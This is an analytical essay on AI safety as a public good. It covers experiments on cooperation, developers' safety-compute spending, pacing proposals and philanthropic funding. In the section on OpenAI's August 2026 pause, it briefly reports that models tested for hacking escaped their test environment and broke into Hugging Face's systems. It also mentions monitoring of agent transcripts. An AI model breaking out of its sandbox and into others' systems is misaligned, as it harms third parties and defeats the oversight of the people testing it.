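The assumption that developers copy success is easiest to defend for a large industry that can learn from many races. A handful of AI companies can plan ahead instead, and if a disaster destroyed the industry, nobody would be left to learn from it. The AI race experiment also gives some reason for doubt. Its players had the same speed advantage of one and a half, but they played unsafe equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, which fall on either side of the 78 per cent threshold. The experiment's rules differed from the model's,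 so this is not an exact test.

Han and colleagues found that the thresholds for a short race stay the same if a disaster also wipes out the safe developer's earnings, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. This reasoning does not apply to a catastrophe in which people would lose far more than their stake in the race.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slows them. If a sanction slows both sides equally and is strong enough to stop the unsafe rival, safe conduct spreads whenever the risk is above 33 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without sanctions. Below 33 per cent, however, sanctions may suppress risk-taking that would benefit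 everyone. Safe developers can also reward one another by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds them up without holding back innovation where the risk is low.

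## How far results from individuals apply to organisations and states

Most of the people in the experiments so far were students or online participants playing for small sums. Applying the results to a company board or a ministry requires assuming that experienced decision-makers react as students do, that teams react as individuals do, and that delegates behave like people who answer to nobody. It also requires assuming that the pattern holds despite an organisation's duties, its need to keep staff, its long dealings with rivals and its far higher stakes.

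### Experienced decision-makers

In *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?*, Butler and Kousser (2015) had American state legislators and undergraduates play the same public goods games. The legislators cooperated more, and more consistently, than the undergraduates. They also reacted less to social elements of the game and more to additional information. If that holds for threshold goods, politicians may respond more than students to news about whether their contribution is needed.

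People who work on climate policy also seem more generous than students. Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt, in *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, invited 1,480 people who had been involved in climate negotiations to an online experiment, and 116 took part. In one task, participants chose between getting \$200 while another person got nothing, and an equal split that ranged from nothing to \$210 each. Their choices imply that, on average, they would have given up the \$200 for about \$82 each, while students in a nearly identical study would have wanted about \$129 each.

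This difference could matter for the five developers' safeguard without a threshold, where a developer saves 4 by not paying. In the model of fairness that Dannenberg and colleagues used, the average climate-policy participant would find being 10 better off than everyone else as bad as losing 5.9, compared with about 3.6 for the average student. Five people with the average climate-policy scores could therefore all keep paying, because their discomfort would outweigh the saving, but five average students could not. One selfish member would be enough to end cooperation even among the climate-policy participants, because the others would also resent being worse off than the free rider.

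Experience in government may not be the cause, because the groups also differed in other ways. Both earned similar amounts in the experiment on average, but that money meant much less to a diplomat than to a student. More than 60 per cent of the students studied economics or business, compared with about 8 per cent of the climate-policy participants. Dannenberg and colleagues also asked participants how a group of their own national representatives would choose. Between 0 and 21 per cent expected the representatives to be fairer than they were themselves, depending on the task and on how fair-minded the participants were.

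Negotiators may also be slower to change their beliefs. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*). Participants estimated how likely various amounts of warming were by 2100. They then saw climate models' forecasts for a particular emissions path and gave estimates for that path. About 19 per cent adopted the forecasts almost exactly, while 18 per cent did not change their estimates. Business students started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the forecasts. Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than other policymakers did, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' positions.

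Slow updating could keep an organisation from contributing. Suppose news about a developer's rivals should raise its estimate of each rival's chance of paying from 30 to 50 per cent. This would raise its estimated chance of being pivotal from 26 to 37.5 per cent, enough to justify paying 10 for a safeguard worth 30. A manager who moved only a quarter of the way, to 35 per cent, would put the chance of being pivotal at 31 per cent, too low to justify paying, and would refuse. However, Bosetti and colleagues studied beliefs about temperature, and people may update differently about their rivals. Policymakers in that study moved closer to the forecasts when they saw every model's estimate and not just a summary, so changing how evidence is presented can help.

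Berger and Bosetti found in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* that 80 policymakers at one conference generally preferred known probabilities to unknown ones, as students do. This preference does not necessarily reduce contributions. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population play a game in which a group's total contribution had to be large enough. Making the odds unknown had no effect on average contributions.

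Wider comparisons offer less evidence that elites and the public respond alike than they first seem to. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both groups and found that the groups reacted differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that most of the experiments had no detectable effect on either group. Among the 30 cases with a detectable effect on elites, the public reacted differently in 19. That share probably overstates the gap, because choosing cases for their strong effect on elites favours those where elites differ from the public. Still, elites and the public may respond differently to something that matters to them, even if neither group reacts to an experiment's wording.

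### Teams

Teams behave more selfishly and more strategically than individuals in most games. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to follow standard game-theoretic predictions. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of research and reached the same conclusion. Team members can correct one another's mistakes, support one another in a selfish choice, and hide their own part in it. They also tend to distrust other groups. In trust games, one player sends money, which grows before the other player decides how much to return. Teams sent less than individuals and expected less back.

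Nearly all the studies of the prisoner's dilemma in one long research programme found that groups cooperated less often than individuals. This suggests that organisations and states may be less willing than individuals to pay for safeguards without a threshold. With a threshold, a team that pursues its own interest may still pay if it expects to be pivotal. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter found that teams did much better than individuals in six coordination games, where players gain by matching their choices. But Garza, Becker and Kugler found that groups cooperated less than individuals in the stag hunt, a two-player game that resembles a weakest-link good. The only reason not to cooperate in that game is fear that the other player won't.

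Perceived pivotality should influence teams more than individuals, because teams seem to give less weight to motives such as warm glow. But teams that distrust one another will think it less likely that enough others will pay. Both predictions are inferences, because these studies compared teams with individuals without varying how likely a contribution was to be decisive. Kugler and colleagues note that few of the studies measured players' beliefs about one another.

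### Delegates

*Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019) is the closest laboratory counterpart to a negotiation over a threshold public good. In the experiment, groups of 12 people were split into four teams, and each team elected a delegate by majority vote. The four delegates then decided how much to contribute, knowing that losses could follow if the total fell below a threshold. When teammates could recommend a contribution, delegates gave significantly less than people who represented only themselves. Each delegate received two non-binding recommendations and gave more weight to the lower one.

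Uncooperative members had a similar influence in some of the team experiments. Kugler and colleagues report a study by Morgan and Tindale in which a single member who wanted to defect persuaded the whole group more than half the time. By contrast, the groups in the sequential threshold game described earlier decided by something close to a simple majority. A company's decision may therefore depend on its most reluctant director or on the director with the median view, and the board's rules and customs probably affect which of them matters more.

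### What an organisation adds

When a board decides by majority, small changes in its members' beliefs may have no effect. Suppose five directors put their company's chance of being pivotal at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and each votes to pay only if their estimate is above 33 per cent. The board votes three to two against paying. If every estimate rises by two points, the result is the same, but a rise of four points wins over the middle director and reverses it. Voting therefore weakens the effect of most small changes in perceived pivotality but strengthens the effect of those that win over the middle director. Groups also tend to discuss what most members already know, so a board may overlook evidence that only its safety specialists have seen.

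A duty to shareholders can limit which benefits a company's managers count. A 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of being pivotal is worth 3 if they count only the company's own benefit of 30, but 15 if they count the safeguard's total benefit of 150 to all five developers. The duty therefore weakens the effect of perceived pivotality on managers who care about others, but strengthens it on managers who would otherwise have paid on principle, whatever the odds. A government that answers to voters has reason to count the benefit to all its citizens, which should strengthen the effect. However, voters may give the government little credit for preventing a disaster they never see, which would weaken the effect.

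A company has a private reason to pay for safety if its staff might leave when it refuses. If refusing would cost it 4 in lost employees and recruitment, the minimum chance of being pivotal that justifies paying 10 falls from 33 to 20 per cent. If refusing would cost 10 or more, the company should pay even if its contribution makes no difference. Pressure from staff therefore weakens the effect of perceived pivotality. Employees could also discourage a company from paying, by leaving one that slows down for one that doesn't.

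When developers deal with each other repeatedly, a payment matters beyond the current round. Suppose three other developers are already paying, so a fourth payment costs 10 and changes nothing today. If continued cooperation would bring the fourth developer a net 20 in each of the next five rounds, paying is worthwhile when refusing has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending that cooperation. With repetition, the decision to pay depends less on being pivotal today and more on being pivotal to future cooperation, which a one-round experiment can't measure.

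The decision rule stays the same when costs and benefits grow in proportion. Paying \$10 billion for a benefit of \$30 billion requires the same one-in-three chance of being pivotal as paying \$10 for \$30. But the satisfaction of giving probably doesn't grow a billionfold. If it is worth \$4 in both cases, it lowers the required chance to 20 per cent in the small case and has no noticeable effect in the large one. Higher stakes should therefore strengthen the effect of perceived pivotality, up to a point. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster would bankrupt it, further harm to the public adds nothing to its financial reason to pay.

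### Why spending rarely reveals beliefs

Observers often infer what an organisation believes from what it does. Dannenberg and colleagues suggested that the United States had hesitated over climate policy because it perceived a low return from cutting emissions, and that European countries took the lead because they perceived a high one. Much of their evidence for those perceptions was the countries' conduct. Yet the US Senate had unanimously objected in 1997 to a treaty that exempted large developing countries, which suggests concern about what other countries would do. The 2010 version of the study, *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?*, attributed regional differences more to national interests than to different views of fairness.

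The same problem arises with companies. Let *L* be the loss probability, *D* the company's own loss in a disaster, *q* its perceived pivotality, *c* the cost of paying and *b* the business it would lose to rivals. Without other motives, it should pay if

*q* × *L* × *D* > *c* + *b*

The table shows five companies deciding whether to pay 10. Only one of them pays, and the other four refuse for different reasons.

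| Company | Loss probability | Own loss in a disaster | Chance of being pivotal | Business lost by paying | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 60% | 50 | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| Doubts the risk | 20% | 50 | 50% | 0 | −5 |
| Doubts its influence | 60% | 50 | 10% | 0 | −7 |
| Fears rivals | 60% | 50 | 50% | 15 | −10 |
| Sees little private gain | 60% | 20 | 50% | 0 | −4 |

An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell the last four apart. A company that doubts its influence may also believe either that too few others will pay or that enough will pay without it.

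Spending can also overstate how pivotal an organisation thinks it is. A company may pay for reliability research because customers want it, without expecting to affect the industry's safety. Governments can likewise adopt goals they expect to miss. At the Paris conference, which set the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, the median participant in Bosetti and colleagues' study put the chance of staying below 2°C at 8 per cent.

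### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more from how spending responds when only one cause changes. In the table, each of four changes would persuade only one company to spend. A convincing test result that raised the loss probability to 60 per cent would persuade the company that doubts the risk, and an agreement that named the payers and raised every company's chance of being pivotal to 80 per cent would persuade the one that doubts its influence. Compensation for lost business would persuade the one that fears rivals, and a liability rule that added 30 to every company's own loss would persuade the one that sees little private gain.

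A real company may have several of these reasons at once, and if it is close to paying, it might respond to any of the four changes. Events also tend to change several things at the same time. A serious accident could raise estimates of the risk, bring regulation closer and make customers more cautious. The best evidence would come from records of companies' spending before and after a change that affected only some of them, such as a liability law in one country.

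Offering a refund would help separate the two kinds of doubt about influence, because it should attract only companies that fear too few others will pay.

Researchers could also ask managers for confidential estimates before the managers set a budget and have a choice to justify. They would need separate estimates of the risk, the company's own losses, its rivals' likely contributions and its chance of being decisive. Rewards for accuracy, like those Gee and Schreck gave their students, would work for rivals' contributions, which researchers can check later, but not for the chance of a disaster that may never happen.

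Public explanations are a poor guide to why an organisation or state acted. When Lange, Löschel and Vogt asked people why regions used fairness arguments in climate talks, respondents tended to attribute better motives to their own region. Internal forecasts, board minutes and rejected budget proposals would be more informative, particularly if their writers did not expect outsiders to read them.

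## What AI developers spend on safety and what they make conditional

AI companies publish few of the internal records that would show what they believe about their own influence. In 2026, though, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, released figures on the computing power (compute) they use for safety. Both also said what they would do alone and what they wanted to do only together with their rivals.

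### What the compute figures count

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excludes the compute that serves customers, so safety work was a smaller share of the company's total compute. If research and development used between half and three quarters of the total, that share was 3 to 4.5 per cent. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On those assumptions, and if the July week was typical, safety compute cost Anthropic very roughly \$300 million to \$450 million that quarter.

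Compute is a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The compute figure also excludes salaries and the time staff spend reviewing what Anthropic's AI agents have done. Software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read the 50 or so most worrying ones.

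Anthropic chose to report compute partly because outsiders can check it more easily than most other inputs to AI research, which could make compute a means of slowing development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, though it doesn't say by how much. This suggests that 6 per cent is what Anthropic spends while its rivals are racing, not the most it would be willing to spend.

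In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 per cent to the compute cost of whatever it covered, and that customers would not pay for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the monitored work had been using 30 per cent of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take a little under 6 per cent of the total. If the system covered everything, it would take 17 per cent. Because the share depends on how much work the system covers, the two companies' figures can't show which spends more.

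In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The company dissolved the team doing this research in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share.

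Even a company that kept such a promise would soon be spending very little of its compute on safety. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year, according to You's estimate. At that rate, a fifth of one year's compute is 7 per cent of the next year's and 2 per cent of the year after that. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's share, although a budget also includes salaries.

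Companies could also raise their safety share by relabelling work they would have done anyway. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define the research that a pacing rule should restrict, rather than safety research. They would count doubtful cases as capability research and ignore activities that use little compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and publish the totals. They think that their basic method would not withstand deliberate cheating, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size matters little for their example of a cap that cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute, but a great deal for a safety share of only a few per cent.

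### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

Extra safety compute has to come either from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable. Gan asks which choice hurts customers less. Gan's model starts with 50 per cent of a developer's compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. The developer's AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control along the way. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. A regulator tries to lower the risk without taking too much service away from customers or delaying any capability by more than 12 months.

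Moving five percentage points of compute to safety research doubles it, whether they come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers cuts customers' compute by a ninth and leaves capability research at full speed. Taking them from capability research slows it by only about 5 per cent, because its speed in the model depends on the square root of its compute. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. But the developer also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when capability research ends.

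The answer depends on how well those chips can serve customers. If they can do so immediately, finishing the research early is worth a lot, and customers should give up some service now to free compute for safety. If the chips are badly suited to serving customers, delay does little harm, so capability research should give up some compute too. In the main scenario, the answer changes when customers would receive 63.5 per cent of compute after the research ends.

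Capability research is the cheaper source in either case if it starts with more than 64 per cent of compute. Gan reports that, according to 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of one leading developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that this developer should slow its capability research. However, the 73 per cent also includes safety work and the company's own use of its models. If those take more than nine points of the 73, capability research gets less than 64 per cent.

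Gan's regulator moves compute to safety at the start because safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. In a version where the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

Gan's model has only one developer, and the 12-month limit on delay stands in for its rivals. A real developer that fears being overtaken will lose more by taking compute from capability research than the model implies, because doing so shrinks its lead. Taking compute from customers reduces revenue, and some of those customers may not come back.

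### Promises that rivals can end

Some of the developers' promises reverse the usual conditional commitment. They take effect immediately but lapse if rivals behave badly.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. That last condition makes the clause a careful version of the replacement excuse, the argument that the harm would be about as likely anyway. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and would do so when it has the most to gain from relaxing its requirements.

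Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The 2023 version had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes that promise as the core of Anthropic's safety effort. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

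The revised policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This condition fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only the leader's pause lowers the current risk. It also lets Anthropic continue whenever its leaders believe another company is ahead, and several companies could believe this about one another at the same time.

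### Calls for coordination

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, a call for pacing. Like other open letters, it is better evidence of what its signatories value than of what they would sacrifice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) sets out a three-step plan. In the first step, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally, it would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The other two steps depend on other parties. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and their governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some agreements between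 companies would be legally difficult without government support.

According to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to the embedded evaluators for the whole industry on 29 September. In the essay, published in November, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development more generally. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This statement is even less binding than a company policy, which Anthropic could rewrite.

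On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those questions, the proposal is not a conditional commitment, because nobody can tell when it would take effect.

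### Choosing a common limit

OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set a limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that developers agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would give developers a known number to aim for, which usually helped groups succeed in the threshold experiments. It would help only if every company measured perplexity the same way and if perplexity tracked the danger.

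Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, found a problem with measuring prediction error per token. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models have a total prediction error of 100 on the same passage, but one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 160. Their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.625, so only one of them has passed a limit of 0.7. Developers could avoid this by measuring error per character.

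Ensuring that the number tracks danger is harder. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki's curve by publishing Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He objected that the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code or solve scientific problems by trial and error. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable by moving compute to that stage, and the rule would give it an incentive to do so.

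### Why developers attach conditions

The decision rule predicts conditional promises when perceived pivotality is low, because a company that doubts its restraint would make a difference has good reason to wait for others. But a company that was sure of its influence would make the same promise if it feared losing customers to a less cautious rival, or if it was using its rivals' behaviour to excuse its own.

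The companies' stated reasons differ. OpenAI and Amodei are both worried about rivals. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, and says that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. Anthropic's reason for revising its scaling policy is closer to a doubt about being pivotal, since it held that stopping alone would not make the world safer. This reason also resembles the replacement excuse, because it depends on others carrying on.

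A company that sincerely uses that excuse should support a rule that binds everyone, but a company that fears its rivals should want one just as much. Anthropic's support for such a rule therefore doesn't distinguish between the two motives. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, the company asked governments for the power to block dangerous models, backed by fines that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

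A safety measure that works only if several developers take part, but puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage, would be more informative. If developers still waited for one another, the more likely reason would be that they doubted they were pivotal. The exchange of perplexity curves comes fairly close to such a measure. OpenAI published its curve without waiting, and Anthropic followed about two weeks later. This fits the view that competitive disadvantage is the main obstacle, but one exchange of data is very little evidence, and publishing a curve is much easier than slowing down.

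### Acting alone

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Constantin, two events led to the decision. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework.

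OpenAI had reasons to pause that did not depend on its rivals, although the pause looks like a sacrifice for a public good. A developer is always pivotal for accidents that its own models cause. After the break-in, another incident would have threatened OpenAI's reputation and exposed it to claims for damages. OpenAI also had written rules for critical capabilities, and ignoring them would have been embarrassing. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI thought it could decide how safe the whole industry would be.

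Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down. A company might well react to a rival's pause this way if it cared only about its own costs, or if it honestly considered its own models safer. By September, Amodei was arguing that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators need a different explanation, since no single accident at the company forced it to adopt them. They cost little compared with a slowdown. They may reassure customers, employees and regulators, which would make them worthwhile even if no rival copied them. They could also make a later agreement easier to reach. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when companies can quickly see what their rivals are doing.

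How much rivals will learn is less clear. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator METR, examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A rival therefore has to take METR's word for much of the assessment. That may be enough if the rival trusts METR and METR can say openly when a company has broken a promise.

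### The "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can lead the rest of the industry to be more careful, which he calls a race to the top. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

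This amounts to a claim to be pivotal by influencing other companies' choices. In the decision rule as used so far, one developer's payment does not change what the others do. The table drops that assumption for the five developers. Each can pay 10 towards a safeguard that is worth 30 to every developer if three pay.

| Chance that each other developer pays | Safeguard works if this one refuses | Safeguard works if this one pays | Expected gain from paying |
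|---|---|---|---|
| 30% either way | 8% | 35% | −2.1 |
| 30%, rising to 50% if this one pays | 8% | 69% | 8.1 |
| 70% either way | 65% | 92% | −2.1 |
| 70%, falling to 50% if this one pays | 65% | 69% | −8.9 |

Even a small influence on the others can make paying worthwhile. In the second row, a rise from 30 to 34 per cent would have been enough. But if the others respond to the payment by saving their own money, as in the last row, it achieves almost nothing. A company that believes in the race to the top should therefore invest more than its direct effect on safety would justify, and one that expects others to free ride should invest less.

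Amodei relies on his own experience and has an interest in the conclusion. The dates when companies published their safety frameworks offer an outside check. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. This order fits his account. However, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

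Later events are just as mixed. Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down soon after he made it, and the White House accord adopted something like his proposal for embedded evaluators. But after two and a half years, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Evidently, too few rivals had followed its example and made the same promise.

If rivals adopt a practice mainly to compete for staff, the race to the top should work best for measures that are visible, popular with engineers and not too burdensome. Few companies would give up a year's lead to win over job candidates. Another difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. His theory can therefore justify building more powerful models sooner, which is the opposite of pacing. He writes that Anthropic has often given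 up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

### Whether pacing serves the incumbents

Some critics think leading developers call for pacing to protect their position. According to an analysis from Fudan University, observers have linked Anthropic's proposed slowdown to its planned stock market listing and to efforts to manage its valuation, because the proposal and the listing plans came so close together. Amodei says opponents have accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning it wants rules that would benefit itself.

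Self-interest could be part of why a company supports a joint slowdown. A joint limit protects the leader from being overtaken, and large companies can most easily afford auditors and lawyers. The limit could also save money. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66 per cent of compute without pacing, leaving at most 34 per cent for customers. With pacing, customers get 51 per cent. If customers will pay for the extra service, a joint slowdown could raise developers' revenue, so a company might support one without being willing to give up anything for safety.

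One good reply is that a cap on capability restricts the most capable company first and lets others catch up, so the leader gives up its chance to pull further ahead. Another is that Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt small companies. They would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and only if the developer earned more than \$500 million from AI or spent more than \$1 billion on AI research and development. A third is that a proposal can be right even if the person making it stands to benefit.

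The details of the legislation a company proposes are a better guide to its motives than its general support for regulation. In June, Anthropic said that a federal law should override state laws only if it was at least as strong as the company's own framework. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked later in the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no new law. He also credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost. Both observations are consistent with a company that will pay for safety up to a point and would like the rules to cost it as little as possible.

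## Philanthropists, investors and AI safety funding

A philanthropist mostly supplies money, which other donors can also supply, so a grant may determine whether a project exists or may only replace money that someone else would have given. This differs from a developer's decision to pause a dangerous model, which no one else could have made.

### Counterfactual impact and crowding out

The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a project to test AI models needs \$1 million, and each of two funders thinks the project would do as much good as \$1.5 million of its other grants. If nobody else would pay, the first funder's grant makes the project happen. If the second funder would have paid, the grant's impact is whatever the second funder achieves with the \$1 million it saves.

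Crowding out occurs when one donor's gift leads others to give less. In the alliance model, the small country buys no defence because the large one has already bought enough. Donors who enjoy giving for its own sake should cut back less when others give, because they get no warm glow from someone else's gift.

Donors can also hold back simply because they expect someone else to give. The table shows one funder's net gain from the testing project, in millions of dollars. If both funders offer to pay, they split the cost.

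| | Other funder offers | Other funder waits |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0 |

This is a version of the volunteer's dilemma. If the funders cannot communicate, there is an equilibrium in which each offers to fund the project half the time, so it goes unfunded a quarter of the time and each funder gains 0.75 on average. If they agreed to split the cost, each would gain 1.0. Agreements like this on who funds what are called donor coordination. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) warns that funders who use one another's decisions as a benchmark can end up in this kind of "game of chicken".

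Counterfactual impact is the right measure for deciding whether to give, but it is misleading for dividing credit. If a project needs two grants and would fail without either, each funder can truthfully say the whole project depended on them. Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. In this example, each funder gets half the credit. NunoSempere considers it impossible to calculate true Shapley values for work on existential risks, and suggests reducing estimates of impact in proportion to the number of people a project needs.

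The same essay estimates what funders should be willing to pay. Dividing the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk gives about \$5.4 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk. Imagining the largest project humanity could realistically mount gives a ceiling of about \$3 billion. The first figure comes from work done several years before the essay was published, and it rises as more money becomes available. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 500, so they rule out few grants.

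### Who funds AI safety

Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* justifies philanthropy in this field on the grounds that companies have only weak commercial incentives to invest in safety. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

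Coefficient Giving committed \$168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and \$351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than \$1 billion in 2026, and committed \$352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is \$160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

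The table gives estimates for six large funders from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | \$400 million | \$1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | \$60 million | \$350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | \$0 | \$250 million |
| Macroscopic | \$30 million | \$100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | \$35 million | \$30 million |
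| Schmidt Sciences | \$10 million | \$20 million |

Coefficient's share of the six funders' total falls from 75 per cent in 2025 to 57 per cent in 2026, even though its own giving more than doubles. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because Longview, for example, mainly advises other donors.

Totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists spent \$9 billion to \$15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies \$450 million to \$750 million for AI safety, about as much as the six funders gave a year later, after several of them had expanded.

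The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become much larger than any of the others. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With \$167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about \$167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it gave away about \$41 million that year. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved \$1 billion in grants for all causes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is 0.6 per cent of its assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally one.

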